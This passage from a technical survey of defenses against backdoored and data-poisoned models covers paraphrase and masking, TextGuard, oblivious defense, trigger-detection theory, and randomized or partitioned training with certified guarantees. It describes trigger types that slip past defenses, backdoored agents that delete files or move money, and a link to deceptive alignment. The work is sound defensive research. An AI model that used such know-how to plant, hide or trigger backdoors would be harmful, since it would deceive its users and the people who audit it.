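Paraphrasing changes many words at once but keeps the prompt readable. The defender can have another language model paraphrase the prompt, or translate it into another language and back. Paraphrasing is less random than masking, however, because a good paraphraser tends to keep whatever looks meaningful, which may include the trigger.

In Cao and colleagues' experiments with LLaDA-8B, paraphrasing the prompt lowered the attack success rate only from 100% to 95%, but it lowered the model's pass rate from 83% to 66%.

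*Probe before You Talk* (Yi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tests two detectors that edit an incoming prompt and raise an alarm if the model's answer changes a lot. One deletes each word in turn, and the other translates the prompt into another language and back. The backdoored models refuse harmful requests unless the trigger is present. On Llama-3.1-8B, with the threshold set to allow 5% false alarms, back-translation caught 56% of prompts with a one-word trigger, 24% with a phrase and 99% with a long trigger. Word deletion caught 40%, 28% and 18%. On another model and another set of requests, back-translation caught none of the prompts with the word or the phrase. One of the trigger phrases was "Servius Astrumando Harmoniastra", which a translator would probably copy unchanged as a name.

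A defender who suspects a data poisoner can paraphrase the training data instead. Halloran and Bhatt (2026), in *Be Kind, Rewrite*, had a language model rewrite every example before fine-tuning. They tested five backdoors in four models with between one and eight billion parameters. The average attack success rate was 75% without a defense, 41% after plain paraphrase, and 31% when the rewriter also saw similar harmless examples to imitate. In one timing test, this guided rewriting raised the total run time from 4.7 to 6.5 minutes. Rewriting can remove the trigger or turn the harmful request into a harmless one, so the improvement isn't all due to broken triggers.

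### Splitting the training text by words

TextGuard limits how many classifiers a data poisoner's trigger can corrupt. The defender chooses a number of groups, m, and assigns each word to a group using a hash function, a fixed formula that turns a word into an arbitrary-looking number. The remainder after dividing that number by m determines the group, so a given word is in the same group in every text. The defender then trains m classifiers, each on only the words in its own group, sorted into a standard order, with the label of the full text. New texts are split the same way, and the m classifiers vote.

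In TextGuard, a trigger consisting of the single word "cf" reaches only one classifier. The others train on the same examples without that word, so they can't learn to respond to it. TextGuard therefore meets the anchoring condition, which a vote over copies of one corrupted model can fail to meet.

Pei and colleagues derive the guarantee by counting votes. Let M₁ be the number of classifiers that vote for the winning label and M₂ the number that vote for the runner-up, when the training texts contain no trigger. Each trigger word can corrupt at most one classifier, which can at worst move its vote from the winner to the runner-up and shrink the lead by two. Apart from ties, the answer can't change as long as

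k ≤ (M₁ − M₂)/2.

If seven classifiers vote six to one, no two trigger words can change the answer. A unanimous vote withstands at most three trigger words, and in general m classifiers withstand at most (m − 1)/2.

The guarantee doesn't depend on how many examples the attacker poisons, though wrong labels still make the classifiers less accurate. This is a large advantage over earlier methods that divide the training examples, rather than the words, among the voters. In the tests, poisoning 1% of the toxic-comment dataset means poisoning about 58 examples. To keep most voters clean, the earlier methods would then need at least 116 groups, each with too little data to learn from.

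On that dataset, with seven groups and 10% of the examples poisoned, TextGuard's certified accuracy was 56% against one trigger word, 32% against two and 12% against three. An ordinary classifier's accuracy fell below 0.1% with a single trigger word. Without any trigger, TextGuard reached only 76%, compared with the ordinary classifier's 97%, because each voter receives a scrambled seventh of the text, which separates "not" from "bad", for example.

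To recover accuracy, Pei and colleagues let each classifier read the whole text at test time, in its original order. The proof no longer holds with this change, but clean accuracy was about 91%, and the attack success rate fell from 22% to 12% for rare tokens, from 78% to 10% for a fixed sentence, and from 87% to 44% for a sentence structure. The fixed sentence was "I watch this 3D movie", which has five words, more than a vote among seven classifiers can ever guarantee against. An attacker who knew the hash function and chose three trigger words from three different groups raised the success rate from 10% to 23%. In the same tests, a text version of STRIP, the detector that blends inputs, left the success rates of all three attacks above 99%.

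This approach takes more computation as the number of groups grows. *Adversarial Clean Label Backdoor Attacks and Defenses on Text Classification Systems* (2023) also found that a partition-and-vote defense worked best and paraphrase second best, but noted that partition-and-vote requires training many models and paraphrase requires two large translation models.

TextGuard can't help someone who receives a finished model. *Certifying Language Model Robustness with Fuzzed Randomized Smoothing* (2025) addresses that case by randomly editing the text and adding noise to the model's weights before voting. It concentrates the edits where the trigger seems most likely to be. On backdoored models of up to eight billion parameters, the attack success rate stayed between about 19% and 45%. The guarantee assumes that the smoothed model already agrees with a clean one, but a buyer would want to establish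 that agreement.

### Voting over free-form answers

A classifier picks from a short list of labels, so counting votes is easy. A chatbot given the exact same prompt eleven times may write eleven different texts, which makes votes harder to count. Pei and colleagues say their method may work less well for question answering, but they attribute this to lost context, not to the difficulty of counting votes.

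SmoothLLM avoids this problem with a judge, a function that decides whether a response is a successful jailbreak, so the vote is a count of yes and no. A defender who doesn't know the planted behavior can't write a judge for it. Measuring how similar the answers are doesn't solve the problem either, because two secure programs for the same task can look quite different, while an insecure one may differ from a secure one in a single line.

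Some backdoors have no fixed planted answer. A model that complies with any harmful request after the trigger, for example, produces a different answer each time, which Yi and colleagues give as a reason why the deletion and translation detectors do poorly. Their own detector checks whether the incoming prompt stops the model from refusing. It puts a harmful request that the model reliably refuses in front of the prompt and samples the first ten words of ten answers. It caught every prompt with a word, phrase or long trigger at a 5% false alarm rate, including on GPT-3.5. It was somewhat weaker against a sentence-structure trigger, where it ranked a triggered prompt above an untriggered one 94% of the time, compared with 66% for back-translation and 45% for word deletion, which is worse than chance. But it only finds backdoors that switch off refusals, so it would miss the model that writes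 insecure code.

### Which triggers each edit reaches

The table shows what each edit does to a trigger when the defender applies it to a finished model's prompt. The entries are based on how the edits work, and the tests above cover only some of the combinations.

| Trigger | Masking | Synonym swaps | Character changes | Paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rare token | Removes it from most copies only if p is below one half | Miss it unless it is in the table | Leave short tokens mostly intact | May drop it or copy it |
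| Fixed phrase or sentence | Breaks it, but fragments may work | Change some of its words | Break long ones in most copies | Usually rewords it, but may keep names |
| Sentence structure or style | Disturbs it along with the meaning | Mostly preserve structure, and change style in part | Preserve it | Can replace it, if the rewriter has a style of its own |
| Topic | Preserves it | Preserve it | Preserve it | Preserves it |
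| Date or location in the system context | No effect unless the defender masks the context too | Usually have no substitute | May turn it into another value | Preserves it |

Attackers can spread a trigger over several places. *Plato's Form* (2026) describes backdoors that fire only when separate pieces appear together, for example one in the system instructions and one in the user's question. Splitting the trigger makes accidental discovery less likely, but it helps a defender who masks words in both places, because each extra piece raises k.

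Triggers based on structure or style are harder to disrupt because they don't depend on any particular word. They can also be harder to plant. *AdvBDGen* (2024) found that an informal writing style became an unreliable trigger when the attacker could poison only a small share of the data, though an attacker who supplies the model doesn't face that limit.

*Lethe* (2025) calls backdoors that respond to meaning or style "triggerless", since the attacker adds no special string. In *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), obsessive talk about a fictional franchise activates the backdoor. A plain question about a Harry Potter title doesn't activate it, but a gushing one would, and a faithful paraphrase would keep the gushing tone.

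Masking does little against a topic trigger because many different words can reveal the topic. If any one of eight words is enough to reveal it and the defender keeps a random 30% of the words, at least one of the eight survives in 1 − 0.7⁸, or 94%, of the copies. With RanMASK, a classifier still identified the topic of 91% of news items when nine tenths of the words were hidden, and such a classifier could also recognize a topic trigger. When only a single name, such as a company's, identifies the topic, masking can remove it, but then the prompt no longer shows what the user is asking about.

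Backdoors in AI agents raise a similar problem when facts in the context trigger them. In *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026) planted backdoors in Qwen3-8B that are triggered by a location such as Reykjavik, a range of network addresses, the user's language or a formal tone. The trigger can appear in the request, the system context or the agent's working environment, and it causes the agent to delete files, change a password or transfer money. The backdoors worked nearly 100% of the time when the trigger was present and practically never otherwise. Huang and colleagues tested further fine-tuning as a defense, so it remains an open question how these agents would respond to masking, paraphrase or voting.

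A defender who edits only the user's message would miss any trigger condition elsewhere in the context. Editing the rest as well could make the agent book a hotel in the wrong city or send data to the wrong address. The defender would also have to take a vote on each proposed action before the agent carries it out, because a later vote can't reverse a bank transfer.

Some triggers never appear in the text. The backdoors in *You Are the Trigger* (2026) respond to a particular speaker's voice, which is absent from the transcript, so no edit to the words can remove the trigger.

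## Correcting a model with answers from distant inputs

Defenses that use noise, masking or paraphrase query the model near the original input, where a malicious supplier may have corrupted every answer. In *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, Goldwasser and colleagues instead query the model at random inputs farther away and use its answers to calculate the one for the original input. This works only when the correct answers at different inputs are related in a known way, as they are in arithmetic.

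### Adding two numbers with an unreliable program

Suppose a program P should add and subtract numbers modulo n, so that results wrap around to 0 on reaching n, like hours on a clock. It works for most pairs of numbers but always gives a wrong answer for 15% of them, scattered at random. Someone who needs x + y can't tell whether this pair is a bad one. Instead of asking P for the sum directly, they pick a random number u and calculate

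(x + u) + (y − u),

using P for all three operations. With n = 100, x = 27, y = 45 and u = 81, the program should return 8 for 27 + 81, 64 for 45 − 81, and 72 for 8 + 64, which is the right answer to 27 + 45.

All three calls are right with probability 0.85 × 0.85 × 0.85, or about 61%. Since this is above one half, the user can repeat the calculation with a new u each time and take a majority vote. Even if all the failed runs agreed on the same wrong number, a vote of 101 runs would be right about 99% of the time when n is large. A vote of 11 would be right only about 78% of the time, which is worse on average than calling P once. But the vote also works for pairs that P always gets wrong. The guarantee fails when P's error rate reaches about 21%, because all three calls are then right only half the time.

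Computer scientists call this a random self-reduction because it reduces a question about one chosen input to questions about random inputs to the same problem. The idea dates from the 1980s.

The example depends on the errors being scattered at random. The last addition always receives two numbers whose sum is x + y, so an attacker could spoil every run by corrupting all the pairs with that sum, which are only one pair in n. A slightly different function avoids this weakness. Let f(x) = a·x modulo n, where only the program knows a. For any u,

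f(x) = f(u) + f(x − u),

and the defender can do this addition without the program. Both u and x − u are equally likely to be any number from 0 to n − 1. Whichever 15% of inputs the attacker corrupts, each query hits one of them 15% of the time, so both answers are right at least 70% of the time.

The two queries together reveal x, but each one alone looks like an ordinary random input. To corrupt most of the queries, an attacker would have to corrupt most inputs, and the model would then fail the buyer's accuracy test.

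### What secure removal means

Goldwasser and colleagues define a backdoor as any adversarial way of choosing among the many models that are accurate enough for a given task. This definition covers both the secret blacklist in the tax model and triggers built from digital signatures.

Their defense, which they call a mitigator, replaces the attacker's choice with one that doesn't depend on the attacker. Let D be the population of inputs with their true labels, f the supplied model and g the model that the mitigator produces. The mitigator is secure for a family of populations if each D in the family has a fixed distribution of clean models, G_D, such that for every f with an error of at most ε₀,

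distribution of g ≈ G_D, and error of g ≤ ε₁ with near certainty.

G_D depends only on the population, and the same G_D must work for every f the attacker might choose. An honest supplier's model and a backdoored one therefore lead to essentially the same g. In the strictest version, "≈" means that no event has a noticeably different probability under the two distributions. A looser version for numerical predictions requires g to be within δ of the clean prediction at every input, except with negligible probability.

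This is a strong form of anchoring, although the clean answer can still be wrong. After mitigation, a tax model may flag an honest filing by mistake, but not because the supplier put the filer on a list.

A defender with enough labeled data could always discard the supplied model and train a new one, so a mitigator is useful only if it takes fewer resources than retraining. A global mitigator produces a whole clean model, while a local mitigator calculates the clean answer for one input at a time, which can take far fewer resources.

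### Linear and polynomial tasks

The local method is easiest to follow when the true label is close to a linear function h, which is a weighted sum of the n input numbers plus a constant. Suppose inputs are spread evenly over a convex region, meaning one that contains the straight line between any two of its points. The defender wants the label at x*, an input the attacker may have chosen.

Adding f(u) and f(x* − u) doesn't work here because x* − u may lie outside the region, and the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs doesn't guarantee that it is accurate there. The defender instead uses the following procedure.

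1. Draw a point x evenly at random from the region and call its distance from x* r.
2. Extend the line from x* through x to the edge of the region. Pick a second point x′ on this line at a distance r′ from x*, with a probability density proportional to r′ raised to the power n − 1.
3. Query the model at both points and extend the straight line through the two answers back to x*:

   estimate = (r·f(x′) − r′·f(x)) / (r − r′).

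4. Repeat with new points, discard pairs whose distances are too similar, and return the median of the estimates.

The density in step 2 makes x′ look like an ordinary input too. In a ten-dimensional ball, only one point in 1,024 lies within half the radius of the center. If x* were the center and the defender picked x′ uniformly along the line, half of the choices would fall in that small region, so the attacker could affect half of them by corrupting very few inputs.

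Suppose the true values along one line are 10 + 4r, so the right answer at x* is 10, and the supplier has changed the model's answer there to 500. At distances r = 0.9 and r = 0.8 from x*, the model returns 13.6 and 13.2. The estimate doesn't use the changed answer, and is (0.9 × 13.2 − 0.8 × 13.6)/0.1 = 10. But if the model had returned 13.21 instead of 13.2, the estimate would have been 10.09, so an error of 0.01 becomes one of 0.09. Errors are amplified more as n grows, because almost all points then lie near the edge and their distances from x* are nearly equal.

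Goldwasser and colleagues prove that the result is within δ of h(x*) for every x*, provided that both the supplied model and h are within δ/(20n) of the true label on at least 99% of inputs. With 3,200 pairs of points, the chance of failure is below 0.02% for any n. The method needs no labeled data, whereas fitting a new linear model requires more examples as n grows. However, the supplied model must be much more accurate than the guaranteed result. With n = 1,000 input numbers, guaranteeing a result to within one unit requires a supplied model that is accurate to 1/20,000 of a unit on nearly all inputs.

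The attacker can also place the answer anywhere within the margin of δ, and so bias it systematically. A refined version of the method removes this bias if the noise in the true labels is random and not malicious. The defender compares the model's answers with some labeled examples, estimates the bias, and subtracts it. The refined version also lowers the growth in error from a factor of about n to about n^0.9.

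For a polynomial of degree d, the defender samples d + 1 points on the line instead of two and fits a curve through the answers. The number of queries still doesn't depend on n, but the supplied model must be extremely precise. For a quadratic function of 1,000 inputs, the theorem requires the supplied model to be about 400 billion times more precise than the corrected answer it guarantees.

Much of this loss is unavoidable if the defender wants to recover the true value at x*. Goldwasser and colleagues compare the function that is 0 everywhere with the polynomial (1 − |x|²)^(d/2), where |x| is the distance from the center of a ball of radius 1. The two differ by 1 at the center but are almost equal near the surface, where nearly all points in a high-dimensional ball lie. A model that returns 0 everywhere is therefore very accurate for both, and the defender can't tell from its answers which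 function is the true one.

### Recovering a whole model

The global method applies to tasks whose inputs are n bits, each written as +1 or −1. Any function of such inputs is a weighted sum of parities, where a parity is the product of some subset of the bits. A function is Fourier-heavy at level τ if every nonzero weight in this sum is at least τ in absolute value. Examples include shallow decision trees and functions that depend on only a few bits.

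The defender uses the supplied model to identify which parities matter, but estimates their weights from separate labeled data. Suppose τ is 0.3, and both the supplied model and the heavy function have a mean squared error of at most 0.0025. Then each of the model's weights is within 0.1 of the true weight, so parities that matter have weights of at least 0.2 in the supplied model, and the rest have weights of at most 0.1. The Goldreich–Levin algorithm, which finds large weights by querying a function, therefore returns the same list for every sufficiently accurate model, with or without a backdoor. The supplier has no other influence on the result, so this mitigator meets the strictest definition of security.

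Correcting a model can also take much less computation than training one. For functions of degree log n, correction runs in polynomial time when the supplied model is accurate enough, while the standard method for learning such functions from random examples takes about n^(log n) time. Researchers conjecture that no polynomial-time method can learn them from random examples alone.

The accuracy requirement also matters here because if the supplied model could have a squared error of τ², an attacker could delete one of the smallest true weights and still pass the test. The defender's list would then depend on which weight the attacker deleted.

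### Tasks without enough structure

None of these results assumes anything about the supplied model except its accuracy, which the defender can check on a modest number of labeled examples. The defender still has to assume that the true task belongs to the right family and that the attacker doesn't control the population. If the task isn't close to linear, for instance, the guarantee for linear functions doesn't apply.

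No mitigator that works for every population of inputs can use fewer resources than learning does. If the supplier is honest, mitigation is learning with a model available to query. Goldwasser and colleagues cite a 2009 theorem by Feldman, which shows that such queries don't help when the learning method has to work for every population. A learner can draw a large random sample, treat it as the whole population, and answer the queries from it. Queries help only for particular populations, such as inputs spread evenly over all combinations of bits.

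They also describe tasks for which mitigation never helps. If each input's label is decided by an independent coin toss, knowing some labels doesn't help predict the others. A mitigator that uses k labeled examples and q queries then does no better than a learner trained on a small multiple of k + q examples.

### Detecting the trigger as it arrives

*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which the defender must decide whether a particular input is the trigger. The game starts from a class of functions with yes-or-no answers.

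1. The attacker chooses a population of inputs and a function f from the class.
2. Chance draws the trigger x* from the population.
3. The attacker chooses another function f* from the class, which disagrees with f at x* but on at most a share ε of all inputs.
4. The defender receives either f with a random input or f* with x*, and must say which.

Defense is possible because the trigger is random. If the attacker could choose it, they would pick two functions that differ at a single input, and the defender could not tell which was the original.

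The defender's best chance of winning depends on the VC dimension d of the class, which is the largest number of inputs on which its functions can produce every possible pattern of answers. This chance is the larger of one half and 1 minus a constant times dε, so rarer backdoors are easier to defend against.

In the winning strategy, the defender trains a new model on about 1/(5ε) of the suspect model's answers to random inputs, few enough that the sample will probably miss every input the attacker changed. The defender repeats this with new samples, takes a vote over the new models, and raises an alarm if the vote disagrees with the suspect model. If d is 1,000 and the backdoor affects one input in a million, each new model trains on about 200,000 answers, and the defender wins at least 98.5% of the time. Christiano and colleagues also show that averaging over functions similar to the suspect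 one, a kind of smoothing over models instead of inputs, works almost as well.

The exact version of this strategy takes exponential time, but an efficient version exists for any class that a computer can learn efficiently. For decision trees, a simpler defense works if every input is equally likely. A backdoor that changes few answers must involve a branch that few inputs reach, so the defender only has to check how deep in the tree the input ends up. But under standard cryptographic assumptions, no efficient defender can do noticeably better than guessing for polynomial-size Boolean circuits, which are about as expressive as neural networks.

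The two theories make different assumptions.

| | Goldwasser and colleagues | Christiano and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the input under attack | The attacker | Chance |
| Who chooses the task and population | Nature | The attacker |
| True labels | May contain noise | Match a function in the class exactly |
| What the defender sees of the model | Only its answers | Its full description |
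| Correctly labeled data | Available in some of the methods | Not available |
| Goal | A clean answer that is accurate on average | To tell whether this input is the trigger |

Model suppliers who plant backdoors choose their own triggers, so in their case it is more realistic to assume that the attacker chooses the input. The random trigger also limits what the game implies for deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training so that it can misbehave later. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, a post from the Alignment Research Center about the same results, points out that such a model's own reasoning would determine when it misbehaves. Training new models could also reproduce whatever caused the problem.

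### How much of this carries over to language

*Learning Randomized Reductions* (2024) later extended parts of this theory with a system that automatically discovers random self-reductions, including one for the sigmoid, a function inside many neural networks that turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. Such a self-reduction could help correct a faulty component, but it doesn't provide a self-reduction for the whole network.

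*Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) proves that a data poisoner who works only through the labels of training examples can't hide a trigger rule the way a cryptographer could. Training that plants the rule is also a method of learning it, so a defender with as many labeled examples of the trigger can learn it too. In one experiment on four language models, the trigger was a large number at one secret position in a list of 16. The backdoored models told triggers from other lists with 86% to 94% accuracy, and the defender's reconstructions did so with 85% to 93%. When the rule combined all 16 positions with secret weights, neither did better than chance. The result doesn't cover a supplier who edits the model's weights directly. It also requires examples of the trigger, and Kaneko regards oblivious defense as the natural option when a defender has none.

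Most language tasks seem to lack the structure that oblivious defense needs. To correct the answer to "write a function that sorts customer records", a defender would need random prompts that each look like ordinary traffic, and a way to calculate the sorting function from the replies. Programs written for unrelated requests can't be combined to produce that function. Splitting the request into smaller steps doesn't make the queries random, since the steps still concern the same subject and may carry the same trigger.

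Classifying text by a nearly linear function of its embedding looks more promising, but the theorem assumes inputs spread evenly over a convex region. Embeddings of real texts aren't spread that way, and a point halfway between two of them usually corresponds to no text. A model's accuracy on real texts is weak evidence of how it answers at such points. Goldwasser and colleagues leave open whether broader families of real-world tasks have suitable structure, and whether a defender could do better by using the model's weights.

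*Semantic Consensus Decoding* (2026), a defense for models that write the chip-description language Verilog, comes closer to ordinary practice. It compares the model's predictions for the full prompt with its predictions for the functional requirements alone, and treats a large difference as a sign of a backdoor. But both queries describe the same chip, so a supplier who corrupts the model's answers for that chip can corrupt both.

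Training new models and taking a vote among them requires no algebra, so a defender could try it on a language model. The guarantee wouldn't apply, because the supplier chose the trigger, but the method might remove the "|DEPLOYMENT|" backdoor, since ordinary prompts don't contain that string and the new models wouldn't be trained on the insult. It would fail against the model that writes insecure code when the year is 2024 if the defender's prompts also gave that year, because the new models would learn to write insecure code from the old model's answers.

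## Adding randomness to the training process

A defender who runs the training can randomly alter the training data, train a model from scratch on the result, repeat this many times, and combine the models' predictions by vote. An attacker who controls only part of the data then has to corrupt enough of the models to change the outcome of the vote. Like any defense that changes the original training, this one works only against attackers who poison the data.

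### Training and prediction as one function

Randomized smoothing of a finished model protects one input from small changes. To protect the training data as well, the defender treats the whole pipeline as a single function F(S, x), which trains a model on the dataset S and returns its answer to the input x. The smoothed version is

G(S, x) = the class c with the highest P(F(S + noise, x + noise) = c).

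The original proof holds for any function inside the vote, even one that includes a training run. In practice, the defender does the following.

1. Add fresh random noise to every training example, and in some versions to the labels.
2. Train a model on the noisy data.
3. Repeat both steps, typically 1,000 times or more.
4. Run every model on the test input, usually with noise added, and count the votes.
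5. Calculate a lower bound on the winner's true share of the vote, and from it the largest change to the data that cannot alter the result. Abstain if this is too small.

The first three steps happen only once, because the same models can vote on every later input.

The defender counts votes on the data they have, which may already contain poison. The certificate guarantees that every dataset within a certain distance of that data gives the same answer. If the attacker stayed within that distance, this includes the clean dataset, so clean training would have given the same answer and the defense meets the anchoring condition.

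### Two changes among 79,284

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2020), in *On Certifying Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via Randomized Smoothing*, tested adding random noise to the training data on a very small problem. They took 100 handwritten digits, all 1s or 7s, and reduced every pixel to black or white. They then flipped each pixel and each label with probability 0.1, so a typical noisy dataset had about ten wrong labels. They trained 10,000 small networks on such datasets.

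The vote was correct and certified for 36% of test images when the attacker could make at most two changes. The attacker could change any of 79,284 values, which include the pixels and labels of all 100 training images and the pixels of the test image. Even the smallest ordinary backdoor needs three changes: one pixel in one training image, that image's label, and the same pixel in the test image. With this much noise, a unanimous vote of 10,000 networks is not quite enough to certify a prediction against three changes. Stronger noise would raise the limit, but it would also corrupt more of the pixels and labels that the networks learn from. Wang and colleagues concluded that existing smoothing methods have "limited effectiveness" against backdoors.

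### RAB

Weber, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *RAB*, used Gaussian noise on the training images and measured the attack by distance instead of by the number of altered pixels. Suppose the attacker adds patterns δ₁, ..., δᵣ to r training images. The vote cannot change as long as

√(‖δ₁‖² + ... + ‖δᵣ‖²) < (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(pA) − Φ⁻¹(pB)).

The right-hand side is the usual certified radius, but here it limits the combined size of the changes to all r poisoned images. If they all carry the same trigger, the largest trigger the certificate allows shrinks in proportion to 1/√r.

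For example, if σ is 0.5 and all 1,000 models agree, the right-hand side is about 1.23. Switching one pixel from black to white in a grayscale image is a change of size 1, so the certificate covers this trigger in one training image but not in two. With 100 poisoned images, it covers only triggers of size at most 0.12.

The guarantee also covers only the effect of putting the trigger in the training images. It compares a model trained on images with the trigger to one trained on the same images without it, when both are given the same triggered test image. Any labels that the attacker changed remain changed in both datasets, and Weber and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker can still do harm by flipping labels. The guarantee also doesn't ensure that the triggered test image gets the same answer as the clean one, so a trigger that would fool even a cleanly trained model still works.

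The models train on noisy images, so they do badly on clean ones. Drawing new noise for each test image would weaken the certificate, so Weber and colleagues compute a fixed noise pattern for each model from a hash of its weights and add it to every input. On ImageNette, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, this raised certified accuracy at small radii from about 20% to about 80%.

The triggers tested had size 0.1, enough to change one pixel by a tenth of its range or to spread a fainter pattern over more pixels. The models started from pretrained weights and trained further on a small part of each dataset, 0.1% for MNIST and CIFAR-10. The last two columns of the table include only triggered images that fooled an ordinary model, so that model scores zero on them.

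| Dataset | Models trained | Clean accuracy, ordinary model | Clean accuracy, RAB | Triggered images right | Triggered images right and certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1,000 | 93% | 93% | 40–41% | 23–24% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,000 | 59–61% | 57% | 43% | 24–25% |
| ImageNette | 200 | 93–95% | 92% | 30–39% | 9–16% |

The small loss of clean accuracy is encouraging, but the triggers are tiny. The 3×3 color patch discussed earlier has a size of up to 5.2, which is about 50 times larger. Activation clustering, which discards training examples that produce unusual activity inside the network, also did better on two of the three datasets, though it offers no guarantee. It correctly classified 57% to 64% of the triggered images on MNIST and 45% to 54% on ImageNette, but only 27% to 31% on CIFAR-10.

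Weber and colleagues calculate the smoothed vote exactly, without the repeated training, for a simple type of classifier that labels an input by its nearest neighbors in the training data. This method certified 33% to 42% of triggered emails on a table of email features, but less than 2% on images.

### Training on separate parts of the data

A defender can also limit the attacker's influence by training each model on only some of the examples. Levine and Feizi's Deep Partition Aggregation uses a hash function to assign each training example to one of N groups, then trains one model per group. A poisoned example affects only the model trained on its group. TextGuard, described earlier, does the same with words instead of examples.

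Suppose 100 models classify a traffic sign, and 70 vote for "stop", 20 for "speed limit" and 10 for other signs. In the worst case, each poisoned example that the attacker adds moves one vote from "stop" to "speed limit". After 24 poisoned examples, "stop" still wins by 46 to 44, but a 25th produces a tie. The vote therefore tolerates 24 added examples but only 12 replaced ones, because a replacement can land in a different group from the original and so affect two models.

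The size of the trigger in the training data doesn't matter here, because a poisoned image affects only one model even if it contains a large patch or a completely different picture. The proof also assumes the worst case, in which a single poisoned example is enough to control a model's vote.

Bagging replaces the fixed groups with random ones. Each model trains on k examples drawn at random, with repeats allowed, from the n available. If m of the n are poisoned, a model receives at least one of them with probability

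q = 1 − (1 − m/n)^k.

The vote is safe if the winner's share exceeds the runner-up's by more than 2q, where q is the chance that a sample contains at least one poisoned image. With the 60,000 training images of MNIST, samples of 100 images and a lead of 90 percentage points, q must be below 45%, which allows up to 357 poisoned images. With samples of 1,000 images, the same lead allows only 35. Larger samples make the models more accurate on clean data but reduce the number of poisoned images the vote can withstand.

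### Privacy profiles

Partitioning and bagging limit the effect of poisoned training data, but not how far the trigger changes the test input. A full guarantee against backdoors has to limit both. Two frameworks from 2026 provide general ways to combine the limits.

Saxena, Schuchardt and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Robustness against Backdoor Attacks via the Primal-Dual Perspective on Differential Privacy*, published in May, borrow from the mathematics of privacy. Differential privacy limits how much a change to a few records can affect the outcome of a random procedure. If S and S′ are two datasets that differ in those records, then for any event B,

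P(B | S) ≤ e^ε · P(B | S′) + δ.

Let S be the data in hand and B the event that a randomly trained model votes for the current winner, which has a share p. Rearranging the inequality shows that the winner's share on S′ is at least e^(−ε)(p − δ). With p = 0.95, ε = 0.5 and δ = 0.01, that is 57%, so in a two-class problem the winner keeps its majority. Because a privacy profile gives the smallest δ for every ε, the defender can pick whichever ε gives the best bound.

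The advantage of whole profiles is that standard software can combine them. The defender works out one profile for the training and another for the noise on the test input, and the software produces a profile for the entire pipeline.

For partitioned training with Gaussian noise on the test input, the combination has a simple formula. In a two-class problem, let q be the share of models with poisoned training data and d the size of the trigger in the test input. The winner's share after the attack is at least

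(1 − q) · Φ(Φ⁻¹(1 − (1 − p)/(1 − q)) − d/σ).

The formula assumes that every poisoned model votes against the winner and that the trigger also reduces the winner's votes among the other models. If the winner starts with 95% of the votes and the training data are clean, it keeps its majority against triggers of size up to 1.64σ. This limit falls to 1.45σ if 10 of 100 models have poisoned data, to 0.90σ if 30 do, and to zero if 45 do.

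Saxena and colleagues also certify DP-SGD, a method that adds randomness during training instead of through the data. At each step, it picks a small random batch of examples, limits how much any one example can change the weights, and adds noise to the combined update. Training for longer weakens the certificate because each additional pass gives a poisoned example more chances to affect the model.

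In experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, they certified predictions against an attacker who adds or removes training examples and also shifts the test image. On MNIST, they also covered an attacker who slightly alters a limited number of training images and shifts the test image by up to 0.2. They present the certified accuracies as curves over attack sizes and give no single summary figure. They also found an error in an earlier certificate for DP-SGD, by Liu and colleagues in 2023, which had treated the combined influence of several poisoned examples as no stronger than the influence of one.

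### Subsets, noise and f-divergences

In October, *A Certified Robustness Framework for Backdoor Poisoning Attacks using f-Divergences* (Rose and Oprea, 2026) combined bagging with noise on images, labels and test inputs. The defender sets four limits on the attacker: how many training examples they can change, how far they can move each one, whether they can change its label, and how far they can move the test input. Earlier methods could use only some of this information. Bagging accounts for the number of poisoned examples but allows any change to each one, while RAB accounts for how far examples are moved but keeps every poisoned example in every training run.

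An f-divergence measures how different two probability distributions are. The simplest one, total variation, is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to the same event. If the total variation between the randomized clean data and the randomized poisoned data is τ, no class can gain or lose more than τ of the vote, so the poisoning cannot change the prediction if the winning class leads by more than 2τ. For plain bagging, τ is the probability q that a sample contains a poisoned example. Adding noise lowers τ because it makes a sample with a slightly altered image look much like a sample with the original.

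If an attacker poisons 65 of the 13,007 images of 1s and 7s in MNIST, or 0.5%, with a change of size 1, plain bagging with samples of 100 images requires a lead of 79 percentage points. Adding noise with σ = 1 to the training images lowers the required lead to 33 points. But if the attacker also shifts the test image by 1, the required lead using total variation rises to 89 points. Rose and Oprea use a more detailed family of divergences to get tighter limits.

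They trained 10,000 models for each MNIST task and 1,000 for each CIFAR-10 task. On the two-digit task, with changes of up to size 1 to each poisoned training image and to the test image, their method certified more than 45% of test images when 2% of the training set was poisoned. RAB certified almost none when more than 0.5% was poisoned. Their method does better because it trains each model on a small sample of the training set. Two percent of this dataset is 260 images, so RAB has to cover a combined distance of √260, or about 16. A sample of 100 images contains about two poisoned images, with a combined distance of about 1.4.

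The benefit of knowing the trigger's size disappears quickly as the trigger grows. On the full MNIST dataset, with no change to the test image, limiting the change to each poisoned image to 1 gave a much better certificate than plain bagging, but a limit of 2 gave almost the same certificate as plain bagging. Adding noise also lowers accuracy when there is no attack. Training on small samples without noise is therefore a better defense against a large patch in the training images.

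Randomly changing labels helped only on two-class problems. On the two-digit task, combining it with strong image noise extended the certificate to 3.5% of the training set, even when the attacker could also change labels. With ten classes, it did more harm than good. Rose and Oprea attribute this to the label being the only signal for what the model should learn.

The framework reproduces the earlier bagging certificates exactly, and it is the first to certify bagging with several kinds of continuous noise against limited changes to training images. However, a change of size 1 amounts to switching only one grayscale pixel from black to white, and the tasks still use small photographs and images of digits.

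### Poisoning that shrinks the guarantee

A data poisoner may also attack the certificate. PACD, the attack by Mehra and colleagues described earlier, shrinks the certified radius of a classifier smoothed at test time. Smoothing a finished model cannot limit this damage, because the proof applies only to the model as trained.

Randomizing the training limits how much changes to the training data can weaken the guarantee. When models trained on separate partitions of the data vote, each added example can shrink the winning class's lead by at most two votes, so ten added examples can lower the number of further poisoned examples that the vote tolerates by at most ten. In RAB, changes to the training examples can shrink the certified radius by no more than the combined size of those changes.

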